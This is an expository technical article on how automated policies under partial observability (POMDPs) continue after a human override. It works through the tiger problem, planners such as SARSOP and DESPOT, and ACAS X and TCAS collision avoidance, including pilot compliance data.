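# Human override of learned policies under partial observability

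## Partial observability, beliefs and what it means to override a policy

In a human override, a person substitutes their own action for the one an automated system chose. For example, a pilot flies level although the collision-warning computer has advised a climb, or a technician moves a robot arm out of the way by hand and lets go. The system then resumes from a situation that its own choices did not produce, and it can usually observe only part of that situation.

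The standard mathematical model of acting on a partial view is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot navigating a large office building. The robot has a map, but its wheels sometimes overshoot or fail to turn, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. It may become almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, with a small chance of the fifth. It could drive on as if it were on the most likely floor, or first look for a sign on the wall.

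In the model, the *state* s is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's floor, position and heading. An *action* a is a command such as "turn left". The action leads from state s to a new state s' with probability T(s' | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property in the model's name. Instead of seeing s', the robot receives an *observation* o, such as the outline of a junction, with probability O(o | s', a). Each step also has a *reward* R(s, a), a number that might be positive for a delivered parcel and negative for a collision or a drained battery. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.95 a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 percent of its full amount. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the discounted total as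 the expected total reward if every step had a probability of 1 − γ of ending the run.

The *history* is the sequence of executed actions and observations so far. The *belief* b is the probability distribution over states given that history, and b(s) is the probability of state s. A *policy* gives an action for each belief, each history, or each setting of the system's memory. An optimal policy maximizes expected discounted reward.

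### How the belief changes

After each step the belief has to take in the action and the observation. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b':

b'(s') = O(o | s', a) · Σ_s T(s' | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum is the probability of reaching s' after the action, given the old belief. Multiplying by O(o | s', a) gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The denominator, the overall probability of the observation, only makes the new belief add up to 1.

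Kaelbling and colleagues work this through on a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look alike. A command to go east or west works with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot the opposite way, and a robot that would move into an end wall stays where it is. At the start the three plain squares are equally likely. The robot tries to go east and does not see the goal. The first square now has probability 0.10, and the second and fourth have 0.45 each. A robot that had started on the second square would most likely have reached the goal and seen it, so this one probably started on the first or the fourth. If it tries to go east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.736 for the fourth square and 0.164 for the second, while the first stays at 0.100.

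The a in the formula is the executed action, the one that reached the environment. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) also uses the word "executed" in its definition of T. For the robot, a is the command that reached the motors, even if the wheels then slipped, because T already accounts for slipping. The formula has no term for who gave the command, so if a colleague sends the robot east with a joystick, the belief changes exactly as it would if the policy had sent it east.

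Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, make the general point in a remark. While a policy runs undisturbed, its past actions are functions of its past observations, so one could compute the belief from the observations alone, but that belief would be correct only for that policy. A belief that also conditions on past actions does not depend on which policy chose them. The update therefore stays correct after an override as long as the system logs the action it executed. If it instead logs the action the policy would have chosen, the update uses the wrong T. The remark covers actions chosen from the history, possibly with randomization. A colleague who can read the floor number on the wall has information beyond the history, so their choice of action is itself evidence about the state, which the formula omits.

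### Values, and why the belief is enough

Write V*(b) for the best expected discounted reward from belief b, and Q*(b,a) for the same quantity when the next action is a and all later ones are optimal. The Bellman equation on beliefs, which Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, give in a single line, then reads:

Q*(b,a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) V*(b')

V*(b) = max_a Q*(b,a)

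The first sum is the expected immediate reward. The second averages the value of the beliefs that the next observation may lead to. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* at each belief. The difference V*(b) − Q*(b,a), which is never negative, is the expected reward lost when an override executes a, judged on the policy's own information.

The equation treats the belief as the state of an ordinary, fully visible decision problem. This works because the belief is a *sufficient statistic* of the history, which means that once the belief is known, the rest of the history adds nothing to the prediction of later observations and rewards, whatever actions follow. Two robots that reach the same belief by different routes can therefore expect the same observations and rewards if they take the same actions. The most likely state alone would not be enough. A robot that is 51 percent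 sure it is on the fourth floor may do well to look for a sign, while one that is 99 percent sure would probably waste its time, even though the most likely floor is the same for both. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) states the underlying theorem for any fixed sequence of actions, whether or not the actions are good.

All this depends on a correct model. The reward in the equation is an average over b, so the robot appears, as Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge, to earn reward merely for believing that it is somewhere good. This is harmless when T and O are correct, because the belief then gives the true probabilities of the states. But errors in T or O can lead the belief to assign high probability to the wrong floor, which makes the values wrong too.

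The theory is about sixty years old. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and Striebel with a proof of sufficiency for a wide class of control problems. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Aoki developed versions with finitely many steps at about the same time. Computing the values was harder, because beliefs form a continuum and can't all be listed in a table. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, found the structure that made it feasible. With finitely many steps left, there are finitely many plans, each plan's value is linear in the belief, and V* at any belief is the highest of these values. Kaelbling and colleagues brought this work from operations research into artificial intelligence and added their own exact algorithm.

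Each of those plans is a tree, with an action at the root, a branch for every possible observation, and a further action at the end of each branch. A controller can follow such a tree without computing a belief. This is a drawback for overrides because the tree branches only on observations, so after a person replaces an action, the remaining branches are still those planned for the original action. A rule that maps beliefs to actions can supply an action for whatever belief results from the person's action, provided its designers also solved the problem for that belief. Planners like DESPOT keep no long-term plan and search again from the current belief at every step.

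### Four kinds of intervention

In the simplest case, the operator replaces a single action. The history then contains one action that the policy would not have chosen, and the policy resumes at the next step. "Override" on its own usually means this.

A takeover is an override that lasts many steps before control returns to the policy. The belief must be updated at every step, so the belief tracker has to keep running on the operator's commands while the policy is idle. Otherwise, the belief at the end of the takeover still describes the situation at the start. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) counts a change of control as an override only if the autonomous agent was in control and had not requested a handoff. It estimates how often overrides happen from repeated episodes, and allows for operators who step in more readily when the system nears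 the edge of its permitted region. The frequency of overrides also matters for the values, because Q*(b,a) assumes that every later action is optimal. If people will intervene repeatedly, V* is no longer the expected reward.

A stop either ends the run, leaving nothing to continue, or pauses the robot. The model treats a pause as a "wait" action, and the belief needs an update at every step of the pause because people and doors keep moving while the robot stands in the corridor.

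A standing rule forbids certain actions, either always or in certain circumstances. Engineers often build such a rule as a *shield*, a filter that blocks forbidden actions before they reach the environment. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the *belief support*, the set of states that are possible given the history. Updating this set requires knowing which transitions and observations can occur, but not how probable they are. Ignoring probabilities makes the shield more cautious, because it treats unlikely states the same as likely ones. In the four-square corridor, the support still consists of all three plain squares no matter how many times the robot goes east without finding the goal, even when most of the probability is on one of them.

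A standing rule also changes the decision problem, because the maximum in the Bellman equation runs over fewer actions at every later step. If the rule closes the east corridor to a robot, the old policy may still send the robot to the corridor's entrance, where it can go no further, whereas a policy computed with the rule in place would have sent it west from the start. Replacing a single action changes only the belief from which the policy continues, and leaves the decision problem the same.

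### What "safe" may mean

Someone who asks whether it is safe to override a policy may want to know whether the policy continues optimally, meaning that the unchanged policy is still the best one from the belief the override produced. A policy can continue optimally even if the override was a mistake. If the operator has driven the robot to the far end of the building, the policy takes the best way back, but it can't recover the reward lost to the detour.

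Others want an assurance that the expected reward falls short of the optimum by no more than a known amount. Kaelbling and colleagues quote such a bound for the fully observable case. One common method computes values in rounds. If the last round changed no state's value by as much as ε, a policy that acts on the result is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of optimal, which is 38ε at γ = 0.95. The bound is guaranteed, but whether a loss of 38ε is small depends on the task.

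In ordinary speech and in most safety regulation, "safe" means that the probability of a hazard, such as the robot hitting a person, is at most some stated limit. Optimal continuation does not imply this, because an optimal policy maximizes expected reward, and the reward function gives a collision a penalty that is weighed against other penalties. Suppose that a collision reduces the reward by 50 units and a detour that rules it out reduces the reward by 1. Then, other things being equal, the optimal policy drives straight on whenever the chance of a collision is below 2 percent. A robot that passes a hundred such corners, with an independent risk of 1 percent at each, has a 63 percent chance of at least one collision, even though each of its choices is optimal. A collision can even be useful in a POMDP, since, as Kaelbling and colleagues observe, the robot learns from a crash that it has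 driven into a dead end. Avoiding the hazard does not imply optimality either, because a robot that never leaves its charging station avoids collisions but makes no deliveries.

### What a system may have learned instead of computed

Monahan's definition of a POMDP requires every element of the decision process to be known, with only the current state uncertain. Most practical systems don't meet this requirement. They learn from data or simulation what the theory assumes has already been computed, and this learning can enter at three places.

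One is the model (T, O and R). Kara and Yüksel point out that an agent that does not know the dynamics has to learn its solution from observed data, and that this has been hard for POMDPs.

The memory that stands in for the belief may be learned too. Exact belief updates at every step take a lot of computation on a robot, so Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020), in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*, train a neural network to summarise the history instead. Such a summary need not group histories the way beliefs do. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) starts from the point that a language model acting on its history is not a policy on beliefs, so it can act differently after two histories that give the same belief.

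The value function is the remaining candidate. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* calls the exact solution on beliefs optimal when the model is known but often computationally intractable, and Ye and colleagues show why it is hard to compute. A full search tree has a branch for every action and every observation at every step. With five actions and five observations, looking ten steps ahead produces about 95 trillion beliefs. Designers therefore approximate the values, and the approximation is likely to be best at the beliefs that came up most often during computation or training.

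An override can lead to beliefs, memory states and action values that the policy would seldom or never have reached on its own. In a cockpit, on a hospital ward or at a robot arm, we then need to know whether the unchanged policy is still the best one from that point and, if not, which guarantees still hold and how much can be lost.

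## The tiger problem: overriding a policy computed from a known model

The effect of an override is easiest to check in a problem that has a correct model and is small enough to solve exactly. In the tiger problem, from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door or listen. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100 and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. The sound that follows is equally likely to come from either side, so it carries no information. The calculations below use a discount factor of 0.95.

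### The optimal policy and its values

With only two states, the belief can be described by a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the side where the agent has heard it more often. This probability starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.85 after one sound. A second sound from the same side raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970, while a sound from the other side returns it to 0.5. The belief depends only on the number of sounds from one side minus the number from the other.

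At belief b, opening the door that is more likely to be safe has an expected immediate reward of 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. This comes to −45 at 0.5, −6.5 at 0.85 and +6.68 at 0.970. The policy that Kaelbling and colleagues arrive at is to keep listening until the tiger has made itself heard twice more on one side than on the other, and then to open the other door. Under this rule the values at the three beliefs depend on one another:

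V*(0.970) = 6.68 + 0.95 · V*(0.5)

V*(0.85) = −1 + 0.95 · [0.745 · V*(0.970) + 0.255 · V*(0.5)]

V*(0.5) = −1 + 0.95 · V*(0.85)

The 0.745 is the probability that the second sound agrees with the first, 0.85 · 0.85 + 0.15 · 0.15. The solution is V*(0.5) = 19.37, V*(0.85) = 21.44 and V*(0.970) = 25.08.

These are the values of following the rule. To show that the rule is optimal, we also have to check that no other action does better at any belief the agent can reach. The table gives the value of each action, assuming the agent follows the rule afterwards.

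| Belief | Executed action | Q* | Cost of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | listen | 19.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | open either door | −26.60 | 45.97 |
| 0.85 | listen | 21.44 | 0 |
| 0.85 | open the likelier safe door | 11.90 | 9.54 |
| 0.85 | open the other door | −65.10 | 86.54 |
| 0.970 | open the likelier safe door | 25.08 | 0 |
| 0.970 | listen | 24.38 | 0.70 |
| 0.970 | open the other door | −78.28 | 103.36 |

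At net counts of three or more, the agent would open the same door whatever it heard next, so listening again only adds a reward of −1 and delays the reward for opening. This completes the check, because listening changes the net count by one and opening returns it to zero, so every sequence of actions that starts at a belief of 0.5 stays within this series.

### One override

Suppose the agent has heard the tiger once on the left, so its belief that the tiger is there is 0.85, and the operator orders it to open the right door. The expected immediate reward is −6.5. The problem then restarts, which adds 0.95 · 19.37 = 18.40, so Q* is 11.90. The policy would have listened again, which has a value of 21.44. The override lowers the expected return by 9.54.

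The loss from the order is an average that includes the 15 in 100 cases where the order goes wrong. In the other 85, it earns a reward of 10 at once, and an onlooker might well think the operator has saved the agent some pointless listening.

After the door has opened, the belief is 0.5 and the policy listens, as it does at the start of every round. From there it earns 19.37 on average, the highest average possible from that belief. The override reduced the total reward by 9.54 and has no further effect.

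Since the belief often returns to 0.5 under the policy alone, an order to listen at 0.970 is a better test. If the third sound agrees with the first two, the belief rises to 0.995. The policy never reaches this belief without the order, because it would already have opened a door. Its rule still gives the right action there, but the order to listen reduces the reward by 0.70.

### Why the policy continues optimally

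The same holds for any POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations. If a history h of executed actions and observations leads to belief b, then no way of acting from b onwards earns more expected reward than the unchanged optimal policy, regardless of who chose the actions in h.

First, b has to be the true distribution of the state given h, even though the operator chose some of the actions. Suppose that it is, and that the operator now picks action a with probability Pr(a | h). This probability may depend on the history in any way, but not on the hidden state. The probability that the operator picks a, the state becomes s' and the observation is o equals

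Pr(a | h) · O(o | s', a) · Σ_s T(s' | s, a) b(s)

Dividing this by its sum over all s' gives the new belief. The factor Pr(a | h) is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves the ordinary update.

By the Markov property, the future depends on the past only through the current state, so whatever follows h is a new run of the same problem with b as its starting belief.

It remains to show that the optimal policy is best from every starting belief, including those it would not have reached alone. Write R(b,a) for the expected immediate reward Σ_s b(s) R(s,a). The Bellman equation implies that, for every belief and every action,

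R(b,a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) V*(b') ≤ V*(b)

with equality when a is the policy's own choice. Now follow any other way of acting for n steps and apply the inequality at each of them. The expected discounted reward of those n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected V* of the belief at the end, is at most V*(b). Because rewards have a finite limit, the γⁿ term shrinks to nothing as n grows, so the total reward can't exceed V*(b). For the optimal policy every inequality is an equality, and the total is exactly V*(b).

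The argument puts no limit on how many overrides h contains or how bad they were.

### What a series of overrides costs

Write c(b,a) = V*(b) − Q*(b,a) for the cost of executing a at belief b. Let b_t and a_t be the belief and the executed action at step t of a run in which policy and operator both act. Then

V*(b_0) − E[Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_t)] = E[Σ_t γᵗ c(b_t, a_t)]

The left side is the total reward lost to the overrides, and the right side is the expected discounted sum of their individual costs. The equation follows from substituting the definition of Q*, which makes c(b_t, a_t) equal to V*(b_t) − R(b_t, a_t) minus γ times the expected V*(b_{t+1}). When these costs are multiplied by γᵗ and summed over all steps, each V* term after the first cancels against the one from the step before, leaving only V*(b_0) and the rewards. Steps at which the policy acts contribute nothing because their cost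 is zero.

The formula for overrides is a special case of reinforcement learning's performance difference lemma, which gives the performance gap between any two policies in terms of the advantage of each action. For overrides, one of the two policies is optimal and the beliefs serve as states. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* rank the lemma among the field's most important identities.

An impatient operator might order the policy to open the door more likely to be safe after the first sound of every round. These overrides come at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and each lowers the expected reward by 9.54. Their discounted sum is 9.54 · 0.95 / (1 − 0.95²) = 92.96, so the expected reward falls from 19.37 to −73.59. Solving the game directly with this operator included gives the same result. The formula counts each override separately because the policy recovers fully in between. The worst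 possible order, to open the door that certainly hides the tiger, lowers the expected reward by at most 110.

### The conditions

The result depends on six conditions:

- The model is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues also solve a version in which listening is right only 65 percent of the time, and there the agent has to hear the tiger five more times on one side before it opens a door. An agent that went on assuming 85 percent would open after two, at a true belief of 0.775. It would lose 14.7 on average at each such opening while its values promised a gain of 6.7, with or without an operator.
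- The system records the action that reached the environment.
- The operator acts on no information that the policy lacks. Otherwise Pr(a | h) would depend on the hidden state and would not cancel, as happens with the informed operators in Tag, RockSample and the prize-or-frog game.
- The forced action is in the model. If the operator bangs on a door and the tiger may move in response, the agent needs a T and an O for banging, and the tiger problem has neither.
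- The policy has an optimal action for every belief to which an override can lead.
- There are no later overrides to anticipate. The cost formula still gives the right loss if people keep stepping in, but a policy that allowed for them might lose less, which is the question in the off-switch gridworld.

The proof uses all of these conditions. Two of them depend on how the system is built, and the tiger problem is small enough to show how much is lost when either fails.

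### An override that is missing from the log

Suppose that the operator again has the right door opened at belief 0.85, but the log records "listen", the action the policy had chosen. Opening the door resets the tiger's position at random, so the next sound carries no information about where the tiger is. The belief tracker nevertheless updates as if the sound came from listening. With probability one half, the sound comes from the same side as the first one, the tracked belief rises to 0.970, and the policy opens a door. The expected immediate reward for opening that door is +6.7 under the tracked belief but −45 under the true belief of 0.5.

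Listening would have been worth 19.37 at this point, whereas opening a door is worth −26.60, a loss of 45.97. This loss occurs half the time and one step later, so the missing entry adds a loss of 0.95 · 0.5 · 45.97 = 21.84, more than twice the 9.54 lost through the override itself. In the other half, the sound comes from the opposite side and the tracked belief falls to 0.5, which happens to be correct.

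In this problem, the opposite error, forgetting evidence, does far less harm than unfounded confidence. Suppose the log contains "open" but the door jammed and the agent only listened. The tracker resets the belief to 0.5 and discards what the agent has heard. The expected loss is 4.04, because the agent listens again to learn what it already had good reason to believe.

A real agent would presumably notice a tiger. The model leaves this out because the agent observes only sounds, not its reward. But many physical overrides are just as easy for a system to miss, such as when somebody nudges a robot arm that has no force sensor.

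If the designers know that commands sometimes fail to arrive, they can include this in the belief update. Suppose the order to open gets through with probability one half, the agent listens otherwise, and the log doesn't show which happened. A sound from the same side as before has probability 0.745 if the agent listened and 0.5 if the door opened. After such a sound, the probability that the agent listened is 60 percent, and the weighted average of the two resulting beliefs is 0.78. The optimal action at 0.78 is to listen, so the agent avoids opening a door too soon. But 0.78 is not in the series 0.5, 0.85, 0.970, and whoever computed the policy may not have provided for a belief outside it.

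### Policies that do not cover every belief

Kaelbling and colleagues represent the optimal tiger policy as a plan graph, which needs no belief tracker. The agent keeps a pointer to one node, executes the action written there, and follows the edge labeled with the sound it hears. This graph is a finite-state controller, a form of policy that Hansen (2013) improves step by step in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*. The pointer can replace the belief because each node implies which actions the agent has executed. After an override, this implication no longer holds, because each node has outgoing edges only for the action written there.

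Suppose the pointer is at "heard once on the left, so listen" when the operator opens the right door. The controller still follows one of that node's two edges. If the next, meaningless sound comes from the left, the controller moves to the node that opens the right door, and the agent faces an expected reward of −45, as in the previous example. This can happen even if the log is flawless, because the controller has no way to use it.

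An order to listen when the pointer is at an "open" node does a different kind of harm, by making the agent discard three sounds' worth of evidence. Both edges from that node lead back to the start, since opening a door would have reset the problem. The start node is worth 19.37 wherever the tiger is, while the best continuation would be worth 26.71 on average. After discounting, the controller loses 6.97 on top of the 0.70 lost by following the order itself.

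The designers can easily make part of the repair by running a belief tracker beside the controller and, after an override, moving the pointer to the node with the highest value at the tracked belief. In both examples, this restores the optimal continuation. Hansen uses the same rule to choose a controller's starting node.

Choosing a new node after an override works only if the graph still contains the right one. Kaelbling and colleagues delete some nodes from the full tiger graph because an agent that starts at a belief of 0.5 never needs them. At the belief of 0.78 from the unreliable command, the best plan left in the trimmed graph opens after one more agreeing sound, at a belief of 0.953, whereas the optimal plan listens once more. The trimmed graph's plan has a value of 19.95 and the optimal plan 20.44, so deleting the nodes loses 0.49. The loss is small, but the tiger problem has only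 two states and no long detours, so it could be larger in other problems.

In larger problems the solver deliberately leaves out much more. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014) note in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete and infinite-horizon ones are undecidable. Even in the finite case, the time needed for an exact solution may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Point-based solvers therefore update the value function only at a sample of beliefs. This reduces the time for one round of updates from exponential to polynomial, and the choice of sample determines where the values are accurate.

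SARSOP, a solver for robot tasks, samples beliefs close to those that optimal actions can reach from the starting belief. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008) point out in *SARSOP* that this set is usually much smaller than the set that arbitrary actions can reach. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on V*. When the bounds show that one action is worse than another at some belief, it deletes the sampled beliefs reached through that action, because an optimal policy would never go there. An operator might still choose that action, and a suboptimal override of this kind leads to beliefs that the solver is designed to neglect.

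One of their test problems shows how this could matter. An underwater vehicle has to cross a map of 51 by 52 squares, with rocks near the destinations, and can determine its position only along the top and bottom borders. The best policy is to head diagonally for a border, fix the position there, and then pass between the rocks. SARSOP computed a good policy in 72 seconds, compared with 720 for HSVI2, the strongest competing solver at the time. An operator might steer the vehicle straight across to save time, then hand it back among the rocks with its position unknown. Optimal actions avoid this situation, so the solver is unlikely to sample it much. The rewards that Kurniawati and colleagues report come from simulated runs of the computed policy without an operator, so they are no evidence about such a case.

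SARSOP's output gives an action for every belief. Each of the vectors that represent its value function carries an action, and the policy takes the action of the vector with the highest value at the current belief. But nothing ensures that this action is good far from the sampled beliefs. Kurniawati and colleagues recognise a mild form of this problem, in which the approximate policy itself strays slightly from the optimal beliefs into a region with poor values. To address it, they discard a vector only if another one beats it throughout a small neighbourhood of each sampled belief, with a radius of 0.01 or 0.0001 in their experiments. An override can move the belief much further than either radius.

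The stopping rule also applies only to the starting belief. SARSOP runs until the gap between its bounds there is smaller than some ε, or until time is up. The gap at a belief t steps later only has to be below ε/γᵗ, because discounting multiplies it by γᵗ. At γ = 0.95 and 50 steps, that allows a gap of 13ε even on the optimal path. If an override leads to such a belief, that belief becomes the new starting point and its gap is no longer discounted.

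However, both bounds hold at every belief, so an engineer can evaluate them at the belief the override produced. The lower bound is a reward the policy can still achieve if the model is correct. The gap between the bounds is the most the policy could be losing, so a wide gap is a reason to compute the policy again.

### Planning again from the current belief

*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) contrasts offline planning, which seeks the best action for every belief before the system starts, with online planning, in which programs like DESPOT search again from the current belief at every step. An online planner needs no special provision for overrides, because it starts a new search tree from whatever belief follows the operator's action.

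The planner can also adapt when an operator changes the problem. If someone nails the left door shut, the planner removes one action and searches again. According to Ross and colleagues, an offline method must recompute its whole policy after even small changes in the dynamics, and this may take hours or days.

Planning during operation requires computing time when the least is available. A full search tree for ten steps, with five actions and five observations at each step, contains 95 trillion beliefs. DESPOT avoids searching the full tree by sampling a fixed number K of random scenarios and keeping only the observations that occur in them. Ye and colleagues found that 500 scenarios can be enough for some large problems, although in the worst case K has to grow exponentially. With 500 scenarios, the tree for the same ten steps contains at most about 5 billion beliefs. That is still far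 too many to search in a moving vehicle, so the program explores the most promising branches first and returns the best action it has found when time runs out. Ye and colleagues have used this method to drive a golf cart among pedestrians.

A search that stops after D steps also needs an estimate of the value of what follows. Many systems take this from a rough offline solution. If the estimates are wrong by at most ε, an exact search of D steps leaves an error of at most γᴰε at the root. At γ = 0.95, this bound is 60 percent of ε after ten steps and takes 45 steps to fall to a tenth. Replanning after an override therefore helps most when the search is deep enough to return to beliefs that the offline solver covered well. For the underwater vehicle, this would mean looking far enough ahead to reach a border.

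The belief at the root is often an approximation too. Large systems represent it with particles, which are sampled states. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) prove in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* that planning with C weighted particles gives action values close to the true ones, with a failure probability of order Cᴰ · exp(−tC), where D is the planning depth and t depends on the problem and the accuracy required. For a fixed depth, this bound approaches zero as C grows. It doesn't depend directly on the number of states or observations, but a deeper search needs more particles.

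Overrides can leave POMCP, another online planner, with a poor estimate of the state. POMCP builds its next set of particles partly from simulations it ran while planning, most of which try actions that look good. If the operator forces an action that looked poor in the search, few of those simulations apply, and the next search starts with few particles unless POMCP draws new ones by simulating the executed action from its previous belief.

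## ACAS X: an airborne advisory system whose pilots may not comply

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) applies the theory behind the tiger problem to an encounter between aircraft, a problem with millions of states. It advises pilots in the last minute before a possible collision, but the pilots fly the aircraft and can disregard the advice. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which came into wide use in the mid-1990s. Aviation authorities have accepted both as international standards, but TCAS is still the one that large aircraft must carry.

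Both systems can instruct a pilot to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed. These instructions are called resolution advisories, and under standard procedures they take priority over instructions from air traffic control.

### A table computed from a model

The airliner version of ACAS X describes an encounter by five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time left until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. There is a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, and a small penalty for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The state has to include the previous advisory because the reward depends on whether the system strengthens or reverses it.

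The designers compute the values by applying the Bellman equation to states instead of beliefs. They start where the time left is zero and the aircraft either have enough vertical separation or don't, then work back one second at a time until the table is full. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

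The table is therefore computed from a model, not learned from experience, although engineers tuned the penalties over many rounds of simulation. This method is useful for handling overrides because it covers every state on the grid, including states that arise only when a pilot ignores the advice. A solver like SARSOP would neglect many of these.

In flight, ACAS X uses sensor data to update its belief, a set of weighted particles, once a second. For each advisory, it looks up the value at every particle, interpolating between grid points, and takes the weighted average. It then selects the advisory with the highest average. This method, called QMDP, solves the problem as if the state were visible and uses the belief only to average the resulting values.

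The program also applies penalties that are not in the table and that act like standing rules, for example to prevent descend advisories near the ground. The backward calculation did not include these penalties, so the table's value for waiting may depend on a later descend advisory that they will block.

Researchers have tried to replace such tables with neural networks. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to train a network on the entries of a table for horizontal manoeuvres. The network reduced the table from gigabytes to megabytes but ran too slowly for an update every second, so the table stayed in use. Such networks still became early test cases for neural network verification. According to Katz and colleagues, verification tools can check, for instance, that a network always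 advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the other one is below.

A network trained on the table's entries can learn from states that arise only when a pilot disobeys. Cone and colleagues work on a network that instead learns by reinforcement from simulated encounters. An earlier version performed worse than the computed tables, partly because its designers had not properly tuned the penalties. In the simulation, the network's choice steers the aircraft directly, with no pilot who might refuse, so it is less clear how good the network's values would be after a refusal.

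### What the systems assume about the pilot

TCAS chooses its advice by projecting flight paths. If straight-line paths bring the aircraft too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the weakest advisory in that direction that still gives enough. These projections are *open-loop*, meaning they do not account for a pilot who responds differently. Further rules can strengthen or reverse the advice later, but only in situations the designers foresaw.

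On 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, following an air traffic controller's instructions, while the second descended as TCAS advised. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing the second aircraft's advisory to a climb when the first crew did not comply, but its logic did not allow this. Designers later modified the logic for this situation.

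In the tiger problem the log entry was missing, but at Überlingen TCAS had evidence of the first aircraft's descent, because it tracks the altitude of nearby aircraft. No rule turned that evidence into a reversal. ACAS X includes the vertical rates of both aircraft in its state. If a crew descends against its advice, the sensors detect the descent, and the next lookup uses values computed for two descending aircraft. The penalty for a reversal is small compared with that for a near collision.

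Even so, a reversal may not be available immediately. When both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, one leads and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". ACAS X enforces the message by adding a large penalty for violating it, so the following aircraft may be unable to reverse until the leader does.

The backward calculation also needs probabilities for the pilot's future behaviour. ACAS X models the response delay with a geometric distribution instead of a single value, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting in every second. If this chance were one in five, the average delay would be five seconds, as in TCAS, but 11 percent of pilots would still not have responded after ten seconds. The table therefore favours advice that allows for a slow response.

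In this model, the action is the advisory itself, which is executed when the cockpit system announces it. The transition probabilities T model whether the pilot then climbs. A disregarded advisory is therefore not an override in the strict sense, and the log of executed actions stays correct. T is the weak point because, under the geometric distribution, every pilot eventually responds, and one who has waited ten seconds is as likely to start in the next second as one who has just heard the advisory. A real pilot who has waited that long may have decided not to comply, and none of the five state variables records this.

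A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A pilot in level flight who accelerates at a quarter of g reaches a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute in 3.1 seconds and gains 100 feet in about 5.6. If the advisory comes 20 seconds before a collision with a level aircraft at the same altitude, the pilot has about 14 seconds to start climbing. If pilots have a one in five chance of starting each second, only 4 percent start too late. If a third of pilots have decided to ignore the advisory and the others behave as assumed, 36 percent fail to climb in time. Measuring the vertical rate every second corrects the system's estimate of the present state, but its forecast of what the pilot will do remains wrong.

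### How often pilots comply

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has measured compliance with TCAS from radar recordings. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, taken from twelve months of data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest European airspace. In the worst categories, pilots complied correctly in about a third of cases.

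The result depends on the definition of compliance. A pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes needs 8.1 seconds to go from level flight to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, so a check at eight seconds comes slightly too early. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore repeated the assessment at 12 and 16 seconds and added a second scoring method that allows for reaction time and limited acceleration. Compliance with some types of advisory improved with time, but pilots often flew corrective climb and descend advisories incorrectly, regardless of how long the advisories lasted.

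Drozdowski and Michalski report in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* that, overall, pilots followed 38 percent of advisories, and in 58 percent of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly higher after 12 seconds, but pilots still failed to fly almost a third of advisories correctly.

Accounts of the study differ on what share of pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction, the most dangerous response. The air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA reports 34 percent, while FlightGlobal gives a maximum of 22 percent. The study has two scoring methods and several editions, which may account for the difference. Its first draft dates from July 2020, so the figures describe behaviour from some years ago, and they concern TCAS rather than ACAS X.

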